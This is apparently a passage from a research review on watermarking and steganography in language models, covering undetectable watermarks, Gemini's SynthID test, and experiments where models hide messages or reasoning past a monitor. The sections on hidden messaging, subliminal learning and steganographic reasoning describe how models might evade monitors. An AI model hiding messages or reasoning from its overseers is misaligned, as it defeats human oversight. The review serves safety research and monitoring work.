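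Their program writes each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary, and chooses each bit with a keyed number, as in the sign-off example. The numbers come from a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The function takes the key, the position in the text and a label for the answer. Without the label, the same prompt would always get the same answer. The detector also needs the label, but the program can't simply print it in the text.

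Christ and colleagues use the opening of the answer as its label. The program starts writing with ordinary random numbers and adds up the surprise of each bit it chooses. When the total reaches a set level, say 128 bits, the text so far becomes the label and the program switches to the keyed numbers. The detector tries every possible opening as the label.

The proof that nobody can detect the watermark without the key has three steps:

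1. Imagine replacing the pseudorandom function with a truly random one. Anyone who noticed the difference would have broken the function, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist.
2. A truly random function returns a fresh random number for every new input. If no two answers share a label, no input ever repeats, and every bit has exactly the model's probability.
3. Labels almost never repeat. An opening with at least 128 bits of surprise has a probability of at most 2^−128. A billion answers form about 2^59 pairs, so the chance that any two share a label is at most 2^−69.

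To find the mark, the detector gives each bit a score of ln(1/*u*) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − *u*)) if it is 0, where *u* is the keyed number for that position. In unrelated text, the average score is 1. In watermarked text, where the bit is 1 with probability *p* and *H* is its entropy, the average is

(*p* − *p* ln *p*) + ((1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)) = 1 + *H* × ln 2.

The signal is proportional to the entropy. If each sign-off counts as one bit, the average score is 1.67, so a hundred watermarked sign-offs score about 167 in total, while a hundred unrelated ones score about 100, give or take 10.

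Short or predictable answers get no watermark. Llama3's chat answers can carry 0.67 bits per token, so an opening with 128 bits of surprise takes about 190 tokens, and the detector needs more text after that. Christ and colleagues prove that every undetectable watermark has a limit of this kind, because a predictable answer appears so often that any change in its frequency would be noticeable.

A company could also publish the key. Anyone could then detect the watermark, but the text would be as good as before by any measure that doesn't depend on the key. Slowness may be a bigger drawback of the scheme than any loss of quality. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) noted that the scheme still lacked experimental validation and that existing evaluations suggested it was slow.

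### From one bit to a message

*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) extended this watermark to carry any message. A simple method would be to watermark the text with a different key for each possible message, but the receiver would have to try every key, about a million for a 20-bit message.

Zamir's scheme sends the message one bit at a time, using each bit as an extra input to the pseudorandom function. The receiver computes two running scores for the text, one assuming the bit is 0 and one assuming it is 1. When either score passes a threshold, the receiver records the corresponding bit and starts on the next. The sender can compute the same scores, so both know where each bit ends, and the sender can correct an error later in the text.

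Nobody without the key can feasibly tell text with a hidden message from ordinary output, whatever the message is. If the text's entropy is spread fairly evenly, the message length can grow in proportion to the text length. The scheme is not very robust to edits.

In Zamir's example, Llama 2 writes an email asking a professor for an easier exam, and about 150 words of it conceal the initials "OZ", encoded as 10 bits. At the 2.37 bits per token that Bai and colleagues achieved on Llama 2, the same passage could hold more than 350 bits. Zamir's receiver doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities, but this convenience limits the sender to a much shorter message.

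### The live test on Gemini

Google DeepMind ran the largest quality test, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Their watermark, SynthID-Text, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It draws candidates from the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In every round, a keyed function gives each token a 0 or a 1, and the token with the higher value advances. Ties are broken at random. The tests generally used 30 rounds. Watermarked text contains unusually many tokens with high values, which the detector looks for.

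When each match has two candidates, the tournament leaves the probabilities unchanged. The keyed values give each candidate an equal chance of winning, so the winner is in effect a random choice between two ordinary draws.

Matches between three candidates would change the probabilities. Suppose the program draws "Thanks" twice and "Cheers" once. "Cheers" should win a third of the time. But both copies of "Thanks" have the same value, so "Cheers" wins outright in a quarter of cases, loses in another quarter and ties in the remaining half, where it wins a third of the time. Its overall chance of winning is therefore 5/12, or about 42 percent. Google DeepMind offers a version with larger matches for users who will accept some loss of quality in return for easier detection.

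For the live test, Google sent a random share of Gemini users' questions to a model with the two-candidate watermark and an equal number to the same model without it. Across about 20 million answers, the thumbs-up rate users gave was 0.01 percent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 percent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Google then began watermarking Gemini's answers routinely.

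The number of ratings matters more than the number of answers, because many users never click either button. If one answer in a hundred received a rating, each version would have about 100,000 ratings, enough to reliably detect a difference of about half a percentage point. A noticeable loss in everyday use is therefore very unlikely. But users may not notice a wrong answer, so their ratings are weaker evidence about accuracy.

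In a smaller test, Dathathri and colleagues asked people to compare watermarked and ordinary answers from Gemma 7B-IT to 3,000 questions that call for an explanation. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark also made no significant difference to perplexity or scores on standard benchmarks. It increased the time to generate each token by 0.57 percent.

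### Losses on code and multiple choice

Piet and colleagues compared four watermark designs, testing more than 1,200 combinations of design and settings. The models wrote book reports, stories and fake news articles, and another language model rated them. For each design, the researchers looked for the settings that made the watermark easiest to detect while lowering the rating by no more than 1 percent. The green-list design needed only about 60 tokens for detection at commonly used temperatures.

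This result shows that a watermark can change a model's probabilities without noticeably harming its prose. But the researchers selected the settings for good quality on these tasks, so performance on other tasks is a better test. Quality held up on legal research, French book reports, translations and short summaries. It fell where answers have little room to vary:

| Task and model | Watermark | Result |
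|---|---|---|
| Programming, Llama 3 8B | None | Passed 17.5% of tests |
| Programming, Llama 3 8B | Green list | Passed 11% of tests |
| Programming, Llama 3 8B | Keyed random numbers | Passed 11.5% of tests |
| Multiple choice, Llama 2 | Green list | 5–10% more mistakes |
| Multiple choice, Mistral | Green list | 2–7% more mistakes |
| Multiple choice, both models | Other designs | No loss |

On multiple-choice questions, the bonus for green tokens pushes the model towards a wrong answer when it gives several options similar probabilities. Mistral's accuracy fell less because it more often gave one option a much higher probability than the others.

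The proof that keyed random numbers leave probabilities unchanged requires fresh numbers, so it does not rule out the loss in programming. This version computed each number from the previous three tokens, and because code often repeats short sequences, the same numbers kept recurring. Kuditipudi and colleagues saw a similar effect in prose when they asked for a list of 20 films, and text with this kind of watermark visibly repeated certain tokens.

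Watermarked code passed as many programming tests as unmarked code only when the scheme drew its random numbers from a sufficiently long fixed list. The most efficient of these schemes left a detectable watermark in 28 percent of programs, and in none at lower temperatures. Watermarking therefore either lowered the quality of code or was usually undetectable.

### Newer unbiased schemes

*Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* introduced a way of favouring certain tokens without changing their average probabilities, and later schemes have made such watermarks easier to detect. The scheme in *Improved Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) splits the vocabulary into groups and uses the key to select the group to favour at each token.

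For the sign-offs, the key would select one of two sets of probabilities, each half the time. One set gives "Cheers" 80 percent and "Thanks" 20 percent, and the other always gives "Thanks". On average, "Thanks" still has 60 percent and "Cheers" 40 percent. A detector with the key will find the word whose probability the key raised 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in unrelated text.

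Chen and colleagues also measured how often detectors recognised watermarked text from Llama 2 when they wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary texts:

| Watermark | Average probabilities | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Green list, bonus of 0.5 | Changed | 39% |
| Green list, bonus of 1 | Changed | 87% |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | Changed | 99% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, stronger version | Unchanged | 89% |
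| *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models* | Unchanged | 89% |

One unbiased watermarking scheme reportedly improves detection by more than 10 percent over the best earlier unbiased schemes. Leaving the average probabilities unchanged therefore no longer reduces detectability much in ordinary prose. The scheme also reportedly did not change the perplexity of summaries or machine translation scores.

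### Less variety across repeated answers

Guarantees that a watermark preserves output quality usually hold on average over all possible keys, but a company may use one key for a long time. Suppose 80 percent of keys would lead a model to answer a certain question correctly. If the company's key completely determines the answer, everyone who asks that question gets the same answer, right or wrong. Average accuracy over many such questions is still 80 percent, so testing the model once on each question would not reveal the problem.

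Someone who asks the same question repeatedly benefits less if the attempts are identical, even though each attempt is as good as before. If a model solves a programming problem one time in five, ten independent attempts include at least one success 89 percent of the time, while ten identical attempts succeed only 20 percent of the time.

Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce the problem by treating the secret list as a circle and starting at a random place in it. A list of 256 numbers then allows at most 256 different answers to a prompt. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) adds a random choice among the next few entries after each token, instead of always taking the next one. With two choices per token, a 100-token answer can follow 256 × 2^100 different paths. Detection is also faster than in the circular scheme.

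SynthID-Text has a similar weakness in Google DeepMind's usual settings, which leave the probabilities of any single answer unchanged but make repeated answers to the same prompt less varied. To keep those probabilities unchanged, the program skips the watermark whenever the last four tokens have already occurred in the answer. It can also check earlier answers for those tokens, which preserves variety across answers but makes the watermark harder to detect and takes more computation.

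The watermark by Christ and colleagues preserves variety because its definition of undetectability covers any feasible number of questions. This is compatible with the proof that no detectable watermark can exactly preserve a model's probabilities for repeated prompts under one fixed key, because the probabilities do change, but no one without the key can feasibly measure the change. Wang and Shang argue that no earlier undetectable scheme for text is practical yet, and they add a theoretical one of their own.

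### Images

An undetectable watermark that carries far more than one bit has worked in practice for images. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which gradually turns random noise into a picture. Each number in the noise is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the watermark sets these signs with the kind of code introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024). The signs still look random to anyone without the key, but a key holder can read the code even after some of them have changed. The detector estimates the original noise by running the image model backwards.

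Gunn and colleagues could recover 512 bits even after attempts to remove the watermark, and up to 2,500 bits from unaltered images. The watermark did not lower any of three standard quality scores, and images for the same prompt remained as varied as before. A program they trained to spot watermarks failed on this one but quickly learned to recognise every other scheme they tested. This evidence is mostly empirical, because the proof of undetectability does not cover the settings they used. They advise against using the scheme where undetectability is critical.

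A rival scheme, Gaussian Shading, has a proof of "lossless performance" that applies only to single images. It draws all its noise from one fixed region, so images made with the same key resemble each other. Gunn and colleagues found that the scheme significantly worsened two of the three quality scores, which compare whole sets of images, and that people could easily see the loss of variety.

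## Experiments in which models hide or pass on given information

In most of the schemes described so far, a program outside the model does the hiding. A model that hides a message by itself has to find words, as it writes, that both suit the sentence and carry the right part of the message, and it can't take back a token it has written. It also works with tokens rather than letters, so even counting the letters in a word can be difficult. A model may therefore fail to hide a message even in a text that has plenty of room for it.

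### Asking models to hide a phrase

Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether leading models could pass hidden messages and encode their reasoning. In the message test, a model received an ordinary request and a private phrase of one to four words. It had to answer the request so that another copy of itself could recover the phrase but a monitor would notice nothing odd.

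Under ordinary conditions, the models couldn't get even short messages past the monitor. They could succeed with extra help, such as a private scratchpad and an agreement with the receiver on how to encode the message. A scratchpad lets a model try out drafts and discard them, and with an agreed scheme the receiver doesn't have to guess where to look.

The test recorded whether the receiver recovered the phrase and whether the monitor noticed it. It didn't measure how well the answer served the person who asked, so the results don't show whether hiding the phrase lowered task quality.

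In the reasoning test, models had to track a changing state over several steps. They showed some ability to do this in codes such as hexadecimal, but could rarely hide the steps in an answer to another question well enough to fool a monitor. The best sign of success came from OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Schulz and colleagues report that it gave the right final state 75.6 percent of the time with one subtle scheme and 75.5 percent with another, compared with 72.1 percent without encoding. With 1,200 answers per condition, each gain is only about two standard errors.

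Schulz and colleagues repeated this test on seven models of similar ability and noticed that the instructions for hiding the steps also explained the task more fully than the baseline prompt did. Adding the same explanation to the baseline raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models, and one of the schemes then had no advantage in any model. The other kept an advantage of 3.7 and 5.3 points in two models, but their answers contained the right hidden steps no more often than chance, so hidden reasoning can't explain it. In four other models, trying to hide the steps lowered accuracy on the hidden task, not the visible one, by 5.5 to 9.8 points.

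### Whether the sender or the receiver fails

When a receiver fails to recover a message, the sender may have encoded it badly or the receiver may have misread it. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined the two roles separately. Three models each answered 2,400 ordinary requests and tried to hide a short phrase in every answer, using one of six agreed rules. All three could reason in private before answering. A copy of the same model then tried to recover the phrase, and a program that knew the phrase searched the answer for it.

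| Model | Phrases the copy recovered | Phrases the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 89% | 71% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53% | 50% |

The program found 168 phrases that the receiving model had missed, so the receiver caused some of the failures. The receiver recovered 946 phrases that the program couldn't find, because the program searched only for certain patterns.

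Some of those patterns were not in the instructions. Under one rule, the first version of the program found none of the phrases in Gemini's 400 answers, yet Gemini's copy had recovered 331 of them. The researchers then noticed patterns in word lengths and first letters that weren't part of the rule. Searching for such patterns uncovered phrases in 675 more of Gemini's answers across all the rules. The same search for unrelated phrases in 1,500 answers found nothing, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A monitor that has the agreed rule could therefore still miss the hidden phrases.

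Given the same 158 answers as receivers, Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT 19 and Claude one. The main difficulty was extracting the symbols from the text. In a test on 72 answers, GPT rebuilt 29 messages from symbols it had extracted itself, but all 72 when the researchers supplied the correct symbols. Claude's total rose from 25 to 56.

A receiver can also make up for a sender's mistakes, because a short phrase is fairly predictable even when some letters are wrong. When the researchers changed one letter of the hidden phrase, Gemini still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases, perhaps because it corrected what looked like a spelling mistake.

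Much weaker models hid almost nothing. In a second evaluation, with six models and eight rules, a copy of Llama3.1-8B recovered only 9 percent of the original's messages, and most of those appeared in the answer in plain text.

### What happened to the visible answers

Tailor and colleagues asked a monitor to rate each answer's suspiciousness from 0 to 10, and compared these ratings with ratings of answers the same models wrote when they had nothing to hide. They did not score how correct or helpful the answers were, and they instructed the monitor to focus on unusual content rather than general quality. The ratings are still indirect evidence about quality, because strained writing tends to look suspicious.

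Some of the writing was badly strained. In one answer about a sports league, Gemini hid the phrase "serene lakes" in a pattern that carried one bit per word, 96 bits in all. Part of the answer reads "made the first league set out then with its huge reach". The monitor compared Gemini's answers of this kind with ordinary ones and rated the answer with the hidden phrase more suspicious about 98 percent of the time.

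Gemini's answer reads badly because Gemini used a clumsy method to hide the message, not because 96 bits are too many for a text of that length. The answer has 96 words, or roughly 130 tokens. At the rates that list decoding achieved, Llama3 could hide about 87 bits in 130 tokens and Mistral about 103, with no change in the quality of their ordinary output. This comparison assumes that Gemini's entropy is similar to theirs.

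The models in this experiment also hid more bits than the message needed. The phrases came from a list of 412, so a sender and receiver who both had the list could have identified any of them with fewer than nine bits. The models didn't have the list, so they had to spell the phrase out.

Messages of only a few bits left no such trace. In the second evaluation, Gemini hid four bits in each of 400 answers by choosing between near-synonyms in four places, and a copy of the model recovered every message. These answers had an average suspicion rating of 0.47, compared with 2.47 for ordinary answers. In eight of the 48 combinations of model and rule, the monitor tended to rate answers with hidden messages as less suspicious than ordinary ones. These comparisons are weak evidence of quality, because each model rated its own answers and the researchers didn't match the ordinary answers to the same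 requests. They suggest that a model can hide a few bits in its choice of near-synonyms without outside help, but four bits is far less than the 336 that a 500-token answer from Llama3 can carry.

Another part of the study came closer to measuring quality. An automated editor reworded existing answers so that they hid a different phrase, and a judge scored how well each edit preserved the meaning. For Gemini's answers, edits that replaced the whole phrase scored 8.6 out of 10 on average, while edits that kept the phrase and only reworded the text scored almost 10. Changing the hidden phrase therefore had some effect on the visible content. But the original answers already contained a hidden phrase, so the scores don't show how much hiding that phrase had lowered their quality.

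### Training models to hide messages

Models can also develop hidden messaging without being given a scheme. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), Mathew, Matthews and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train models against an overseer that checked the text, and hidden messaging emerged. Schulz and colleagues point out that these conditions resemble real training.

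That experiment is historically important because it showed that a model can start hiding messages without explicit instructions. It is not evidence that hiding messages leaves task quality unchanged, because a message can get past an overseer that looks for forbidden content even when the answer containing it is poor.

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found in *Now You (Still) See Me* that five models trained to carry a 32-bit secret in their text scored on average 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points lower on general benchmarks than before the training. The loss may come from the extra training rather than from hiding the secret, and the benchmarks didn't score the texts that carried the secret.

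A model's limited skill at hiding messages while it writes may matter less if it can use tools. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents can run provably secure steganography schemes as ordinary code, so the main remaining obstacle is reaching agreement with the receiver.

### Subliminal learning

Models also pass on information that nobody asked them to hide. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered an example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Their experiment has four steps:

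1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it names owls more often than before.

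Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed that subliminal learning occurs but found that it varies greatly between models and traits. Qwen2.5-7B students named Donald Trump as their favourite politician in about 0.06 percent of answers when trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher, and in about 78 percent when the teacher favoured Trump. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect. Some traits shifted in the opposite direction to the teacher's preference. For example, Qwen students of elephant-loving teachers named elephants less often.

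#### How the trait gets across

Telling the teacher to love owls changes its internal calculations, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that most of the internal change amounts to adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the values the model computes as it reads and writes. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's choices acquires a similar vector, which also affects what it says about animals. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, its students acquired almost none of the trait.

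This also explains why the teacher and student usually need the same base model. Different models represent owls differently, so a change that explains one model's numbers has little to do with owls in another. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer between different base models occurs but is weak.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually weakened or vanished when the student model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons.

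Feng and colleagues corrected the last of these results. After they tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the smallest LoRA add-ons passed on the most. With about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights also transferred the trait with orders of magnitude more sequences, so the effect isn't specific to LoRA. They suggest that limiting how much a student can change pushes it towards simple solutions, and that a general fondness for cats may be one.

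#### Why this is not a message

Subliminal learning shows that text can carry information that neither the writer's instructions nor the visible content requires, but not that a model can choose what to send. The teacher model hasn't encoded its preference in the numbers it writes, and they reflect that preference only because the same internal change affects both. The receiving model can't learn the preference just by reading the numbers, and has to train on thousands of examples.

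This would be an extremely slow communication channel. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested ten animals and trained each student on 10,000 number sequences. Identifying one animal out of ten takes 3.3 bits, so even a perfectly reliable transfer would carry only about one bit per 3,000 sequences.

Transfer also seems to depend little on how many choices the text allows. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that transfer grew stronger when they restricted the teacher to one-digit numbers, which leave far fewer choices than three-digit ones. They had expected less transfer. They suggest that the trait's influence is more concentrated when there are fewer numbers to choose from.

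The study didn't measure whether the trait made the teacher's visible work worse. Its filter checked only the format, and one way of continuing a list of random numbers is hardly better than another. The study also used chess moves, which do vary in quality, but didn't check whether they were even legal. The student, however, did get worse at answering the favourite-animal question. Qwen gave a valid answer only about half the time after training on numbers from animal-loving teachers, compared with 99 percent after training on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

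#### Finding the trait in the data

Subliminal learning doesn't meet the standard of perfect security, because the instruction changes the teacher's output distribution, though only very slightly in each example. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple program to distinguish sequences produced by a teacher with a trait from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it would correctly identify the sequence from the teacher with the trait 53 percent of the time, which the researchers regard as close to guessing.

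If that slight edge is real, it would grow as the monitor combined more sequences, just as divergence adds up over tokens. If the sequences are independent and their scores are roughly bell-shaped, a monitor comparing batches of 750 sequences, far fewer than a student trains on, would pick the right batch about 98 percent of the time.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, successfully used this kind of pooling on a related effect. In phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary requests instead of listing numbers, and its preference can pass to students built on other base models, even after a filter has removed every explicit mention of it. Jürß and Liò averaged the meaning of all the answers in a dataset, subtracted the average for comparison answers without the preference, and listed the 20 words closest to the result. When the comparison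 answers came from the same teacher model, the list included a word related to the hidden preference 97 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 7 percent. When they came from other models, as they would if the monitor didn't know the teacher, the detection rate was only 57 percent, with 11 percent false alarms.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to use the changes in a student model's weights to identify traits it has acquired, without access to the training data.

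## Experiments in which models must reason through hidden text

A model that hides a ready-made message can look up the next piece whenever it needs it. A model that reasons through hidden text has to work out each piece as it writes. Suppose it must secretly track a coin through a list of instructions to flip it or leave it, while visibly answering a question about breakfast. For each instruction, the model must:

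1. recover the coin's last state from the text it has already written;
2. apply the instruction to get the new state;
3. choose wording or formatting that stands for that state;
4. keep the answer about breakfast sensible.

Hidden messaging requires only the last two steps. Encoded reasoning, which doesn't have to look innocent, requires only the first three.

A model chooses each token in one forward pass, a single run through all the layers of its network. In a standard model, the last layer's output can affect later tokens only through the token the model writes. A long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, and a model can hide the chain only by hiding every step.

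A model that reasons through hidden text may get the hidden task wrong, or its visible answer may get worse. Only a worse visible answer would help a monitor that checks quality, but nearly all the measurements in these experiments concern the hidden task.

### Two early demonstrations

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to hide a single reasoning step. The model answered political questions from users who gave their year of birth and said whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To agree with a user, the model had to work out the election year, recall who won and infer the user's politics. A version that answered immediately matched the user's views 54 percent of the time. Another version learned to begin with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for a different election year, and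 matched the user's views 80 percent of the time.

Writing anything before an answer gives a model extra forward passes, which might help even if the words mean nothing. To rule this out, Roger and Greenblatt trained a third version to start its response with one of the same 18 sentences, chosen at random. It did no better than the version that answered immediately, so the gain came from the hidden year.

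The demonstration doesn't show that a model can invent a code or carry out a chain of hidden steps. The researchers supplied the code in 2,000 training examples, and after two of the six training runs the model still failed to use it accurately. The visible text was also easy to produce, because once the model had picked a stock sentence, it could write the rest from memory.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) studies longer chains of thought written in a code the model found for itself. McCarthy, Georgiev and colleagues (2025) describe some of the underlying experiments in *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* They trained a small Qwen model to track a coin through a series of flips, rewarding correct answers and penalising the usual words and letters for heads and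 tails. In some runs, the model learned to write other letters instead.

The model relied on those letters. When the researchers fixed the first one in advance, accuracy fell from 98 percent to between 50 and 56 percent. If the coin is equally likely to show either side after the first flip, a fixed letter is wrong half the time, so a model that computes every later state from that letter should be right about half the time.

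But the text was still recognisably a list of coin flips. The model had changed the symbols without disguising its reasoning as an answer to something else, so this is encoded reasoning at most. A commenter suggested that one pair of letters might abbreviate "same" and "different", which a reader could guess. In a multiplication task, the model avoided the penalty by using synonyms and look-alike symbols that any reader would understand. The experiments also had no cover task, so they can't show whether hiding reasoning makes a visible answer worse.

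### Comparing the three abilities

Schulz and colleagues tested hidden messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning side by side. They switched off the models' separate chain of thought and had the models hide their reasoning steps in their answers instead. Each test of steganographic reasoning combined an ordinary request, a hidden calculation and a rule for recording every intermediate result in the answer. Most of the rules used formatting, which doesn't change the meaning of the text.

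The hidden calculation was either the shell game or a running sum, for which the model recorded only the remainder after division by two or three. A model can do much of a running sum internally, so a correct answer proves less for the sum than for the shell game. The monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated the visible text's suspiciousness from 1 to 10, and a text counted as covert if it scored 3 or less.

The first experiments used prompting alone, giving eight leading models a description of the task and two worked examples. Several models could hide values that the prompt supplied. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, recorded 87 percent of them correctly with an average suspiciousness of 1.2. When the models had to compute the values themselves, essentially no combination of model and rule was both accurate and covert. The models typically recorded the first few values correctly and did no better than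 chance on the rest.

On the shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately, and only GPT-5.5 did better with encoded reasoning. Giving GPT-5.5 up to five worked examples helped its encoded reasoning but not its steganographic reasoning.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model. The model had to track a state of 0 or 1 over five steps while answering a mathematics question. The reward rose with the share of hidden values that were correct and fell with the monitor's suspicion. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. After 760 training steps, its encoding accuracy in steganographic reasoning was still 69 percent.

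That figure sounds better than it is. A model that gets the first two values right and guesses the other three would average

(2 + 3 × 0.5) / 5 = 70 percent.

The results for each position fit this pattern. The first value was always correct, and accuracy was near chance from the third onwards.

Letting the model design its own code didn't help either. Over ten steps, encoded reasoning reached 98 percent and messaging 99 percent, while steganographic reasoning stayed between 54 and 59 percent, where guessing would give 50.

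### Training on worked examples

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model happens to try. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by training the model to imitate correct examples. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to record 95 percent of the hidden values correctly. For runs that never reached 95 percent, it gives their length and final accuracy.

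| Model | Running sum, messaging | Running sum, steganographic reasoning | Shell game, messaging | Shell game, steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not in 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not in 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not in 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not in 19,000 (50%) |
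| Inkling | 1,000 | Not in 2,000 (36%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Steganographic reasoning worked in six of the eleven cases and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps.

Two of the five failures are weak evidence. Schulz and colleagues stopped Qwen's shell-game run and the run with Inkling, by far the largest model, after only twice as many steps as messaging had taken, and none of the six successful runs had finished by that point.

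Progress could also be sudden. On the running sum, Qwen got no nine-value sequences completely right until step 4,300, and it still got fewer than 10 percent right at about step 9,500. About 900 steps later, it got more than 90 percent right. Results from a run stopped at step 9,000 would have suggested that the model couldn't learn the task.

### A task full of arbitrary choices

The results changed when the visible task was a packing problem. The model had to choose the items worth the most in total without exceeding a weight limit, by trying many random packings and keeping the best. Since it didn't matter which packings the model tried, it could hide a value in each choice.

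With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden state through 24 steps and recorded every value correctly. Its final hidden answer was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it answered without written reasoning. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The other eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, dropped to chance accuracy at some point in the sequence.

GPT-5.5's gain could have come from extra computation rather than from reading its hidden values back. It wrote 24 lines before giving the hidden answer but only one in the comparison, so it had many more forward passes in which to compute. Extra text doesn't always help, though. When Schulz and colleagues re-tested the experiment by Zolkowski and colleagues, they had Qwen3-235B write an ordinary answer before stating the hidden result. It was right 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent without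 the extra text.

Reinforcement learning was also effective on the packing problem. Within about twenty training steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 100 percent encoding accuracy over nine steps, and the monitor's suspicion fell during training. With supervised fine-tuning, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B learned messaging by training step 25 and steganographic reasoning by training step 50.

In real training, nobody would reward a model for each correct hidden step, so the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for the final hidden answer only. The smaller Qwen model stayed near chance for all 40 training steps. The larger one reached 100 percent by step 30 and also learned to record every intermediate value without being rewarded for it. However, the prompt still supplied the code. The result also wasn't covert by the researchers' own standard, because suspicion averaged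 5.2 and had fallen only to about 4 when the run ended.

Everyday work involves many choices of this kind. Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors pay special attention to one example, the variable names in an AI agent's code.

### Corrupting a hidden value

The researchers tested whether trained models used their hidden text by replacing one recorded value with a wrong one and letting the model continue. The error should carry forward if the model reads its own text, whereas a model that computes everything internally should return to the correct values.

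In the two successful reinforcement-learning runs on the packing problem, 84 percent of later values in one run and 71 percent in the other were consistent with the error. This held wherever the error occurred, so these models evidently used their hidden text.

The Qwen model that had learned the running sum responded differently to early and late errors. When the researchers changed the first, second, third or fourth value, only 2.5, 8, 19 and 45 percent of later values followed the error, respectively. When they changed a value further along, 80 to 95 percent did. The model could apparently redo three or four steps internally but needed its hidden text for anything longer. The failed runs also stopped getting values right within the first few positions, which suggests that they never went beyond what they could do internally.

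Other models gave mixed results. After an error in the running sum, 53 percent of Inkling-Small's later values followed the error and 24 percent returned to the correct sequence. For Nemotron-3-Super, the figures were 28 and 43 percent, so it may have succeeded on this task more through internal calculation than through hidden text. On the shell game, between 32 and 52 percent of later values followed the error, and many of the rest matched neither the error nor the correct sequence. The corrupted text could also confuse the models because it is unlike anything they saw in training. Schulz and colleagues think there is good but not conclusive evidence that their successful models reasoned through hidden text.

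### A comparison with meaningless dots

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) compared hidden reasoning with filler tokens, in this case 400 dots. Filler tokens are meaningless text that gives a model extra forward passes without recording any results.

Five Claude and GPT models had to solve arithmetic problems, equations or mazes while answering an unrelated question. They had to hide their working in the first letters of successive sentences. Karpov adjusted the difficulty for each model so that it could solve nearly all the problems with ordinary written reasoning but few without it.

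An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor (Claude Sonnet 4.6) detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it wrote the dots first. The success rate was zero in most of the 18 combinations of model and problem type, and at most 11 percent in the rest. With ordinary written reasoning, the models solved at least 92 percent of the problems in 17 of the 18 combinations.

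Karpov also counted the problems that a model solved with only one of the two methods. A hidden-text answer counted only if the monitor detected no visible work on the hidden problem.

| Model | Solved only with hidden text | Solved only with dots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
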